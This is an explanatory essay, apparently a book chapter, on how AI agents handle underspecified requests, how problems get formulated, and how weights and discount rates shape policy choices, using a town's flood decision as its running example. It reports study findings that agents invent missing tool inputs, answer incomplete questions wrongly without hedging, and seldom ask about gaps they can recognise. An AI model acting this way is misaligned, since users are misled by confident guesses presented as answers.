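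### Agents with part of their instructions missing

Most experiments deal with the simpler case, in which someone has the answer. Researchers take a complete task, cut something out and see what the agent does. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *LHAW* with office work, code repair and tasks that require several software tools. They removed information about the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. One payroll task originally required the agent to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The researchers removed any mention of the calculation but kept the names of both files and the columns of the spreadsheet to produce.

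Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the cut tasks to see whether the missing piece mattered. They called a cut outcome-critical if every trial failed, divergent if some trials succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. They discarded cuts that produced a different valid task, for example when a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. This left 285 cut tasks.

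The main score, pass@3, counts a task as solved if at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. In some runs, the agent could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the complete instructions but would answer only questions about the missing part. The table gives the average share of tasks the models solved.

| Source of the tasks | Complete instructions | Part missing | Part missing, agent may ask |
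|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the initial fall depends partly on the study's design. Pu and colleagues selected tasks that the models could already handle and chose the mix of harmful and harmless cuts. Half the cuts to MCP-Atlas tasks were outcome-critical, compared with 31 of 100 in code repair.

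On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask questions, and GPT-5.2's rose from 14% to 76%. Asking helped much less on the office tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts and gained only 6.5 percentage points.

The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of attempts, depending on the type of task. In code repair, asking raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. On the same tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and neither improved. A language model used to grade the attempts found that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any, and that the two Gemini models asked too few in 27% and 31% of theirs.

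Whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions depends on how much time each question takes. On MCP-Atlas, it solved about one extra task for every fourteen questions, while Sonnet 4.5 solved one for every six. In the mayor's example, each question takes half an hour and a rescued report saves ten hours. Fourteen questions would therefore take seven hours, and even GPT-5.2 would save three hours overall.

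Agents can adjust how many questions they ask when told how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, but its gain in partial progress in the second case was still about two-thirds of that in the first.

### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

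The mayor might well give the job to a deep research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. A program can't simply pass or fail such a report, so Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used rubrics in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* A rubric is a list of points that a judge uses to score an open-ended answer.

In one study of what people leave out of their requests, three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote their queries until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first had lacked. Of these 176 first queries, 45% left out the scope, such as the place, period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. Some lacked more than one of these.

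Wen and colleagues then built UNDERSPEC-DR by removing the same kinds of information from complete queries in three existing benchmarks. They scored each answer against the complete query's requirements. On one benchmark, ResearchQA, removing all three kinds lowered Tongyi-DR's score from 0.84 to 0.33, DR Tulu's from 0.79 to 0.29, and that of GPT-5.4 with search tools from 0.61 to 0.22. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Missing scope or terminology generally lowered scores more than missing preferences, so the mayor would do better to name the coast and the period than to describe the report's format.

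Citations were about as reliable with cut queries as with complete ones. With complete queries, 50.5% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims they accompanied, compared with 50.9% for the most heavily cut queries. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

In one medical example, the complete query asked about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the query didn't mention the tonsillectomy, the answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood from the lungs, a mistake that checking every citation would not have revealed. The answer's rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

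Removing details from a query doesn't always lower the score, though. An answer about how the drug methotrexate treats eczema kept its perfect score after Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from the query, because the agent covered severe cases anyway. Answers also get no credit under the rubric for addressing a broader question well if the complete query was narrower. The scores measure how well the agents guessed what the user wanted, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the report is bad.

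In 74% to 93% of runs on the most heavily cut ResearchQA queries, the agents showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. They stated an assumption in 6% to 13% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18%, and the other two agents in about 1% or less. On another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated assumptions in about half its runs but asked for clarification in only 1%.

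Runs in which the agent stated an assumption still lost quality, and in three of the four types of cut they lost more than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. If so, the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also leave out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the reader can correct it. For example, a mayor who sees "assuming a borrowing limit of $20 million" on page one can correct the figure in a minute.

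### Recognising a gap without asking about it

An agent that fails to ask about a gap in a request may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to tell these cases apart using 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

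When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most identified the ambiguous ones fairly often, in many cases 60% to 80% of the time. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, perhaps because they took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer.

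The gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it is real, but it may be too generous to say that the models know which questions are ambiguous. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, judging roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

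*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found more frequent requests for clarification in a preregistered test of five newer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The researchers asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became a question about which tribe "this chief" led. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete versions. The rate may be higher because the models are newer, or because the gaps are easier to spot, since "this chief" plainly refers to someone the user has not named.

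When the models did answer, they were wrong 39.1% of the time on complete questions and 52.0% of the time on incomplete ones. A reader would have had trouble telling which answers to distrust, because 75.3% of the wrong answers across both versions contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models mostly either asked or answered as though nothing was missing. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

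Agents that use tools show a similar tendency. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which agents tended to invent missing inputs for a tool when they could have asked for them. It also describes a test in which ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations went on.

Incentives probably explain part of this. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that a test which counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a clarifying question scores nothing. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimated that between 16% and 53% of the questions in four widely used benchmarks are underspecified, which gives models plenty of opportunity to guess. The paper's title is one of those questions. The answer key gives Manchester City, though the question doesn't specify the championship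 or the year.

Models scored lower on underspecified questions, and mostly improved when another model rewrote the questions to include the missing details. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so the improvement is an upper limit. The program that identified the underspecified questions was also right only about three-quarters of the time. Even so, a model that learned to stop and ask would do badly on a sizable share of these tests.

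### Training models to ask

Telling a model to ask when necessary is not enough to make it ask at the right times. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions about tables in financial reports. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists different figures for 2018 and 2019. When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training to imitate good conversations, it gave better answers but never asked for clarification.

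Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. One teaches the model how to ask. After the simulated user replies, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is proportional to the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. A vague question that gets no useful reply gets a reward of about zero. The copy stays fixed so that the reward doesn't shift as the trained model changes.

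The other reward teaches the model when to ask for clarification. If a question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing for not asking.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answer score, which measures overlap with the correct wording, rose to 0.795, from 0.581 after imitation alone. Most of its requests for clarification would still be unnecessary, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, the model would request clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones.

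In software work, a question must also be one the user can answer. A user can usually copy an error message but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports and studied which questions led to successful repairs. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, rewarding it for questions that were new, specific to the bug, answerable and aimed at the information that mattered most.

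A separate coding agent used the answers to attempt each repair. It fixed 22.4% of the bugs when no questions were asked, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions (an average of 3.0 per bug) and 35.6% with GPT-5's (5.1 per bug). With the complete reports, it fixed 41.6%, so CLARITI's questions closed most of the gap. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. They attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's information.

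M R and colleagues obtained the largest gain in recovered information, using requests for images. They removed up to fifteen details from long descriptions of photographs and trained a model to recover them by asking a simulated user. Allowed one question per missing detail, the model recovered 78.2% of the details, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it did no better than before training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. However, when the trained models could choose when to stop asking, they tended to stop too early and missed details they could have recovered.

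This is also one of the few results that researchers have confirmed with real people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to reproduce reference images and could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, they came closer to the images with fewer questions and in less time. The other training studies used simulated users, which show impatience only if programmed to.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) helps explain why such different methods work. It reports that without a reward for reducing uncertainty, models default to safe, generic questions that yield little information. A question like "Could you tell me more about your goals?" rarely annoys anyone, but it would not reveal the mayor's borrowing limit.

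### Requests that began complete

In nearly all these experiments, the experimenters started with a complete request and removed part of it. The simulated user had the missing piece, and answers were scored against what a good answer to the original request looked like. This makes the results measurable, but the tasks are underspecified rather than ill-structured in the full sense. Pu and colleagues discarded tasks that had turned into new valid ones and left aside requests with several legitimate interpretations.

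Adding the details the mayor forgot would not make the request a task like these, because nobody has settled the residents' disagreement. A model trained to recover hidden details could even make things worse if it treated the mayor's indecision as another missing detail and kept asking for an answer.

The queries that Wen and colleagues collected most resemble the mayor's situation. Their three researchers wrote the incomplete versions themselves and added detail only after reading an answer. They probably had some of that detail in mind from the start and may have worked out some of it only after seeing the agent's answer, but we can't tell which was which from the records of their queries.

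## Settling what the problem is before solving it

A mayor could answer every question about borrowing limits and tide records and still not have told the assistant what the problem is. "What should we do about the flooding?" could be a question about the sea, people or money. A formulation is a statement of what the problem is, including its goal, limits and relevant facts. The town's three options look very different under different formulations.

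### Three formulations of the flood problem

If the problem is to keep the sea out, WALL is the natural answer, though a tide gate or a line of dunes might be alternatives. BUYOUT is ruled out because restoring the marsh means letting the water in. STAGED remains an option only as a way to delay building a wall.

If the problem is to keep people safe, a wall is one method among several. BUYOUT moves people out of danger, while better roads and warnings let them leave in time. Raising the houses on piers, which the council never discussed, is another method. Defining the problem this way also reveals a drawback of the wall, since it may encourage people to build behind it, and a flood that came over the top would then reach more of them.

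If the problem is to keep the town solvent, the council has to compare debt, repair bills and tax revenue. A wall might be affordable if the national government paid half, but could bankrupt the town otherwise. Buying out homes costs money at the start and takes them off the tax roll, but the town would no longer have to repair the lowest streets after every storm. Insurance also becomes an option, even though it doesn't prevent flooding.

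How the problem is formulated also determines what the assistant looks up. An agent trying to keep the sea out would study tide records and wall heights. It could gather accurate evidence for hours without learning how many people on the lowest streets can't drive.

Dunn calls formulating the wrong problem a Type III error, by extension from statistics, where a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a missed effect. He illustrates it with a fable from the management theorist Russell Ackoff. Tenants in an office building complain about the wait for the lifts. Engineers suggest more lifts, faster lifts or a computer to direct them, but the rent wouldn't cover any of these. An assistant suggests putting mirrors in the lobbies. This gives people something to look at, and the wait no longer seems long.

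Dunn treats the mirrors as the correct formulation and the others as errors, which seems too quick. In his telling, the poor lift service was also affecting employees' work, and mirrors don't shorten the wait. They were the right answer only if people minded the boredom more than the lost time. In the town it is even harder to say which formulation is right, because a family on the lowest street and a taxpayer uphill can have different formulations that each fit all the known facts.

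Dunn also uses the word "unsolving" for dropping a solution that answered the wrong problem and going back to formulate the problem again. The council can do this cheaply before it builds the wall.

### Procedures for groups that disagree about the problem

Since the 1960s, planners and management researchers have developed procedures, known as problem structuring methods, for people who can't agree on what their problem is. In most of them, a group builds a shared picture of the situation on paper or a screen, so that members can debate the picture as well as argue with each other.

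Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff helped to develop one called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. It relies on the idea that people who back different plans are often making different assumptions without noticing. It goes roughly like this:

1. The organiser divides the participants into groups, putting people who think alike together so that the groups differ as much as possible. In the town, one group might favour WALL and another BUYOUT.
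2. Each group lists everyone who could affect its plan or has a stake in it, and writes down what it has to assume about them for the plan to succeed.
3. The group rates each assumption by how important it is and how certain.
4. The groups present their plans to each other and debate the assumptions that matter most, especially the uncertain ones.
5. They look for a set of assumptions that everyone can accept and build a new plan on it. Where they can't agree, they may commission research.

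The BUYOUT group would have to assume that most households on the lowest streets will sell. This is uncertain, and it matters because if half of them refuse, the town pays for the homes it buys and still has to maintain roads and drains for the rest. The WALL group may be counting on the national government to pay half the cost. The council can check both assumptions before choosing a plan by surveying the households and asking the ministry.

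Horst Rittel, who co-wrote the paper on wicked problems, had by then worked with Werner Kunz on a way to map arguments. Their maps contain issues, which are questions; positions, which are possible answers; and arguments for or against a position. In the town, "Should we raise the wall?" is an issue and "yes" is a position. Somebody objects that the wall would trap rainwater, which raises a new issue, "Who pays for pumps?" Another participant can challenge the original question by adding "Whose safety are we talking about?" The map has no rule for choosing a position. Its main benefit is keeping an objection visible after the person who made it has stopped talking.

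Soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and colleagues developed at Lancaster University, begins with a drawing of the whole situation, including the people involved and their quarrels. The participants then write several short definitions of a system that might improve it, each from a different point of view. A common template is "a system to do P, by means of Q, in order to achieve R". For the town, one definition might be a system to keep the lowest streets dry, by raising the wall, in order to let families stay. Another might be a system to reduce the number of homes at risk, by buying them as owners choose to leave, in order to protect the budget.

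For each definition, the participants work out which activities such a system would need and compare them with what happens now. A system that buys homes, for example, needs somewhere for the sellers to live, so the comparison would quickly show if the town had no vacant housing. The participants look for changes that people with different views can all accept, even if they don't agree on one definition.

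Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from case reports. John Mingers and Jonathan Rosenhead's 2004 review found 51 reported applications up to 1998, including work on the San Francisco Zoo, hospital outpatient services and livestock management in Nepal. The reports show that people can use the methods on real problems, but they don't establish that the resulting decisions were better. Consultants have little reason to publish their failures, and no organisation can make the same decision again without the method to compare the results.

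Experiments have tested one part of Mason and Mitroff's method, the debate at its centre. In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups that argued from opposing assumptions, or appointed a devil's advocate, produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. A town council might reasonably care about acceptance as well as quality, since it has to carry out whatever it decides.

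### How language models begin

A language model can produce a list of assumptions or an argument map in seconds when asked. The mayor didn't ask, so it also matters whether models work out on their own what a problem is. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* provides the largest body of evidence, 192,212 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) from 18 models. Most of the traces came from 16 text models that each attempted 10,597 problems. Another 18,000 were edited examples from a dataset of image problems, so they don't show how any single model reasons unaided.

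For comparison, 236 people recruited online thought aloud while solving some of 30 problems written for the study, which produced 1,346 usable transcripts. The problems were well-structured story problems, diagnosis problems (such as working out why a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages), and ill-structured case analyses. Fifteen of the text models solved the same 30 problems.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 label each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as selective attention (picking out the details that matter) and forward chaining (moving step by step from known facts towards an answer). The models used every element that people used, so any differences lay in when and how much the two groups used each one.

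Models often began solving a problem before they had described it. Forward chaining was the most common first step, opening 36% of traces on problems with a fixed procedure and 45% on diagnosis problems. On those problems, the sequences most closely associated with correct answers began with selective attention.

The study doesn't show that models rush into solving ill-structured problems in particular. Forward chaining was the most common opening, but most traces began some other way. It also wasn't typical of the case analyses, which are closest to the mayor's question. In those, the typical model sequence included selective attention near the start.

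The evidence about checking is stronger. The researchers scored each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) and adjusted for the length of the trace. From story problems to case analyses, the score for verifying individual steps fell by 0.76 for models and 0.16 for people. The score for evaluating overall progress fell by 0.72 for models and 0.08 for people. People also kept slightly closer track of their goals and of what they didn't know on the case analyses than on the story problems, while models did less of both.

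Averaged over the three kinds of problem, models scored higher than people on both verification and evaluation, perhaps partly because people thinking aloud leave familiar steps unsaid. But the models checked less when there was no answer to recompute. The paper suggests that training may explain this, since models learn to verify their work on tasks with checkable answers. If so, the assistant would check its arithmetic on the cost of the wall more carefully than its assumption that the town wants a wall.

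Reading the assistant's reasoning trace may not reveal the mistake. People's incorrect traces scored 1.02 for logical coherence, compared with 1.81 for their correct ones. The gap for models was less than a quarter as large. A mayor could read the assistant's reasoning, see that each step follows from the last, and still have the answer to a different problem.

### Guidance on how to approach the problem

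The same study tested whether instructions could help. For each type of problem, the researchers extracted the sequence of elements most associated with success and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into written guidance. The guidance for dilemmas, in which no option satisfies everyone, was 1,215 words long. Its steps were to identify the conflicting values, the people affected and the uncertainties, then generate several ways of responding, and finally examine the decisive details and check that the conclusion was consistent.

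Fifteen models then answered 50 problems of each of 11 types, both with and without guidance. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models grouped by their accuracy without guidance.

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
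| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

The weakest models lost accuracy overall, probably because following a long plan while solving a problem is demanding, but their results on ill-structured problems hardly changed. The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, and they gained 8.4 points on case analyses. Their gain of 2.0 points on design problems, the kind Simon's architect faced, was within the margin of error. They gained nothing on decisions between fixed alternatives, which is what the mayor's question becomes once someone has listed WALL, BUYOUT and STAGED.

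The large gain on dilemmas calls for some caution. These questions have no known answer, so GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Guided answers may have scored higher partly because they resembled Claude's in emphasis or layout. The researchers also compared the guidance only with no guidance, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of describing the problem first from that of the other instructions in a long prompt.

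The models were also mostly open-weight systems from 2025, and the largest in the guidance test had 70 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable. They may already do what the guidance describes without being told, or they may gain even more from it, as the trend across the three groups suggests.

The paper notes that most research on reasoning gives models problems that somebody has already formulated. Formulation is hard to study because it doesn't produce an answer to mark, and a bad result could come from poor formulation or poor reasoning afterwards.

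### From a description to a planning model

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical use of AI, turning people's descriptions of an environmental problem into a computer simulation that planners can use to test policies. Planners usually do this in long discussions with residents, officials and businesses, whose accounts may be vague or inconsistent. The proposed workflow gives the first draft to a language model, in four steps:

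1. The model reads a plain description and lists the parts of a simulation: what changes over time, what people can decide, how one state leads to the next, what the goals are, and which quantities are random, fixed or deeply uncertain.
2. It describes the problem from the perspectives of different groups, giving each its own decisions and goals within a shared environment.
3. It combines the perspectives into one simulation, in which each group's decisions affect the others.
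4. It writes the simulation as a Python program.

A person checks the result of every step and asks for corrections. Pei and colleagues provide a checklist for the first three steps, which includes items such as the purpose, the people and things involved, and the order of events. For the program, they recommend testing individual calculations, properties the system should have, and complete scenarios. In the second step, they also prompt the model to give separate goals rather than a single weighted score, so that it doesn't decide how much one group's interests count against another's.

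They tried the workflow with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two invented problems. In the first, a town earns money from farming and industry that pollute a nearby lake. The pollution changes from year to year according to this equation:

$$P_{\text{next}}=(1-b)\,P+h+n+\frac{P^{q}}{1+P^{q}}$$

Here $P$ is this year's pollution and $P_{\text{next}}$ is next year's, $h$ is what the town adds, $n$ is what arrives naturally, and $b$ is the share the lake removes. The fraction is the pollution that the lake recycles into its own water, and $q$ controls how sharply recycling rises with pollution. Once pollution passes the level where recycling equals removal, the lake keeps getting worse even if the town stops polluting.

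In the conversation the paper describes in detail, ChatGPT's first draft treated this threshold as a constant, although it depends on $b$ and $q$, which nobody in the example knows for certain. If $q$ is 2, the threshold is about 0.54 when $b$ is 0.42 but only about 0.41 when $b$ is 0.35. A town that relied on the first figure could therefore ruin the lake while believing it was safely below the threshold. The first draft handled the threshold correctly in only one of four runs.

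The second problem concerned a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. Pei and colleagues gave ChatGPT either a full description or a brief one that left out many details. ChatGPT's work at the first step needed 0.8 corrections on average with the full description, compared with 4.5 with the brief one. From the brief description, ChatGPT initially identified none of the ten constants or eight deeply uncertain quantities. It could hardly have guessed some of them, such as the penalty for delivering too little power, and the researchers supplied the missing information.

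Combining the perspectives needed no corrections in any run, but the programs often contained mistakes. One lake program used the wrong formula for natural pollution and searched for the threshold in the wrong range. The market programs mishandled bids exactly equal to the market price. The code could run without crashing and still give wrong results, so the tests were essential. After an average of about three to six corrections over the whole workflow, every program matched the intended problem.

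*LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with ChatGPT-5 on the same two problems. Other common models did slightly worse.

These experiments mainly test whether a model can translate a formulation into a program. Pei and colleagues wrote down the intended problem beforehand and counted an answer as successful if it matched. They also named the two perspectives in advance (in the lake problem, a local community and a regulator), so ChatGPT didn't have to work out whose views were missing. No real residents took part, and the study didn't measure how long people would have needed to do the same work without AI.

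Pei and colleagues preferred the Instant version partly because ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking kept adding parts that the description hadn't mentioned. These additions were needless complications in their experiment, but in the flooded town, an unrequested addition such as drainage behind the wall might be the most useful part of the draft.

### Finding a formulation nobody has suggested

Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, look at how people discover and define a problem before solving it. They argue that people tend to settle for the first formulation that seems good enough, and often prefer a familiar problem they know how to solve. A language model can read more material than a team and offer alternative formulations. They propose that people and models search together for signs of trouble, decide whether there is a problem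 worth solving, reframe it several times, and try out the result on simulated users.

They illustrate this with an invented company whose productivity app is losing users' attention. The model o3-mini identifies three possible problems: a cluttered screen, too little personalisation and poor links to other software. The team picks the first and, after several rounds with the model, redefines it as a problem of mental effort. Then o3-mini invents 30 typical users and simulates their reactions, and the team switches to the problem of poor links. The example explains the procedure well but gives no evidence that the final choice was right, because the same model suggested the problems and invented the users who ranked them.

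Their second example is a real case, violence in Sydney's Kings Cross nightlife district. Dorst describes how designers there came to treat the area like a music festival, where organisers plan for crowds, transport and things to do. Sabbah and Li asked o3-mini for new ways of seeing the problem. Its answers were, in order, "complex urban dynamics", "socio-environmental interactions", a view based on media coverage, and a "dynamic urban laboratory". Its answers covered managing the district as an event only after Sabbah and Li had suggested a music festival.

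The model's earlier suggestions were mostly new labels. Calling Kings Cross an urban laboratory doesn't help a city official decide what to do on Saturday night, whereas comparing it to a festival immediately suggests later trains and more toilets. The mayor's assistant can test a new formulation by checking whether it adds an option, removes one or changes which facts matter.

Sabbah and Li describe their examples as anecdotal, and o3-mini was a small model from early 2025. They were also looking for one particular idea they already knew had worked. A newer model might not suggest the festival but propose something just as good, and their test would count that as a failure.

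### What the assistant should hand over

In both studies, a person had to supply either the intended problem or the fruitful comparison, so it makes sense for the assistant to show the mayor two or three rival formulations before it writes a long report on any of them. The case for this rests more on argument than on experiment, since neither Pei and colleagues nor Sabbah and Li tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the alternatives. But the formulations take little time to read, and a report on the wrong problem could waste weeks.

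For the town, the page might contain this table:

| Formulation | What it leaves out | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sea out | What happens to people if water comes over the wall | Most families want to stay, and engineers expect the wall to cope even with a high estimate of sea-level rise |
| Keep people safe | The loss of a neighbourhood, and who pays | Many residents of the lowest streets could not get out quickly in a flood |
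| Keep the town solvent | Harm that never appears in the town's accounts | The town is close to its borrowing limit, and the national government won't help |

The middle column shows what each formulation leaves out, because a formulation is most misleading when its omissions are invisible. The last column lists what the mayor could find out. A survey can show how many families want to stay, and the fire service may know how long an evacuation would take. These facts can strengthen the case for one formulation, but they won't settle the residents' disagreement about values.

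The mayor may not have to choose a formulation right away. Better flood warnings make sense if the aim is safety, and they may also be cheap enough for a council worried about money, so the town could start on them while it argues about the wall. If the mayor rejects all three formulations and writes a fourth, the assistant has lost one page of work.

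## Setting criteria when people disagree about what matters

A council that agrees on what its problem is may still disagree about which answer is best. The town's council might want people to be safe, the budget to balance and the marsh to recover, and no option does best on all three. Each of these aims can serve as a criterion, a respect in which one option is better or worse than another. Suppose the assistant scores the options from 0 to 10 on each:

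| Option | Safety | Low cost | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| BUYOUT | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| STAGED | 5 | 8 | 6 |

### Weighted scoring

To get from these scores to a ranking, somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. The most common method is weighted scoring. An analyst gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

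$$S(a)=\sum_{i} w_i\,s_i(a)$$

Here $S(a)$ is the total for option $a$, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i(a)$ is the option's score on that criterion. With weights of 0.6 for safety, 0.3 for low cost and 0.1 for habitat, WALL gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. Other weights give other winners:

| Weights (safety, low cost, habitat) | WALL | BUYOUT | STAGED | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
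| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 | WALL |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 6.3 | BUYOUT |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 | STAGED |

The scores are the same in every row, so an assistant that picks the weights has picked the policy.

Weighting the criteria equally is still a choice, and it makes BUYOUT the winner, with 6.7 to STAGED's 6.3. The result also depends on how the assistant divides up the criteria. If it splits low cost into "cheap to build" and "cheap to maintain", reuses each option's low-cost score for both, and weights all four criteria equally, STAGED wins by 6.75 to 6.0, even though nobody in the town has changed their mind.

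A weight also means little until people know what a point on each scale stands for. With weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for cost, one point of safety makes up for two points of cost. If a point of cost is $5 million, the council has agreed to pay $10 million for each point of safety. Council members may find it easier to say whether they would pay that than to rate the importance of safety out of ten.

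Adding up the scores is also a choice, because it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, however low. Some residents might insist on ruling out any option with a safety score below 6. That rule excludes STAGED, and BUYOUT then wins even with the weights in the last row.

### The discount rate

Some weights look like technical settings. One is the discount rate, the percentage by which each year of delay lowers the value of a sum. Economists use it to compare the cost of building a sea wall now with the cost of damage that may be decades away. At a rate $r$, damage of $D$ in $t$ years is worth $D/(1+r)^t$ today, so damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 at 2% and about $7,600 at 5%. If a slightly higher wall would prevent that damage for an extra $50,000, the added height is worth the money at 2% but not at 5%. The assistant could state the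 rate in a note under a table, and few residents would realise that the choice of rate had determined the height of the wall.

Economists often build up the rate with a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

The first term, $\delta$, is the discount applied to something only because it comes later. In the second, $g$ is the yearly growth in consumption, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

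Nicholas Stern set $\delta$ at 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. He argued that a person's welfare counts the same whenever they live, so his $\delta$ reflects only a small chance that humanity doesn't survive. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth at 1.3%, the discount rate comes to 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate economics, replied that the rate should match how people actually save and invest. He used 1.5% for $\delta$, 2 for $\eta$ and growth of about 2%, which gives about 5.5%. A million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

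The case for a market rate is that the town has other uses for its money. If it can earn 5% a year, it could invest $7,600 now and have the full $1 million in a century, which is cheaper than adding to the wall. But this helps the people whose homes flood only if somebody keeps the money invested for a hundred years and then pays them. Market rates also reflect what living people want for themselves, and people not yet born have no say in them. But critics of Stern point out that a near-zero $\delta$ seems to require people today to save far more for their descendants than almost anyone does.

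Martin Weitzman started from the fact that nobody knows the right discount rate. If 2% and 5% are equally likely, the average present value of the damage is about $73,000, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.7%, below the midpoint of 3.5%. The further off the damage, the closer this single rate gets to the lower of the two, so Weitzman recommended lower rates for more distant damage. The British Treasury adopted rates that fall in this way in 2003.

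Experts disagree less than they used to. When Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 of them for a 2018 paper, the median recommended discount rate was 2%. Governments still differ. The US budget office lowered its standard rate for judging regulations to 2% in 2023, and in 2025 a new administration ordered a return to the earlier rates of 3% and 7%. An assistant that looks up the official rate may therefore get a different answer when the administration changes.

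### GPT-4's scores for climate policies

The scores, like the weights, need a source. Local governments rarely have the time or money for experts to score every option, so Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, tried using GPT-4. They had it score 13 policies that American towns consider, including green roofs, plastic bag bans and congestion charges, from 1 to 10 on each of 11 criteria. Two criteria were about climate: mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (coping with the effects of warming). The other nine were about quality of life, such as health, community and access to services.

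The researchers then ranked the policies with TOPSIS, giving all 11 criteria equal weight. TOPSIS compares each policy with two imaginary ones, one with the best score on every criterion and one with the worst. A policy ranks high if it is close to the first and far from the second. The top-ranked policy was "complete streets", which gives walkers, cyclists and bus passengers as much consideration as drivers.

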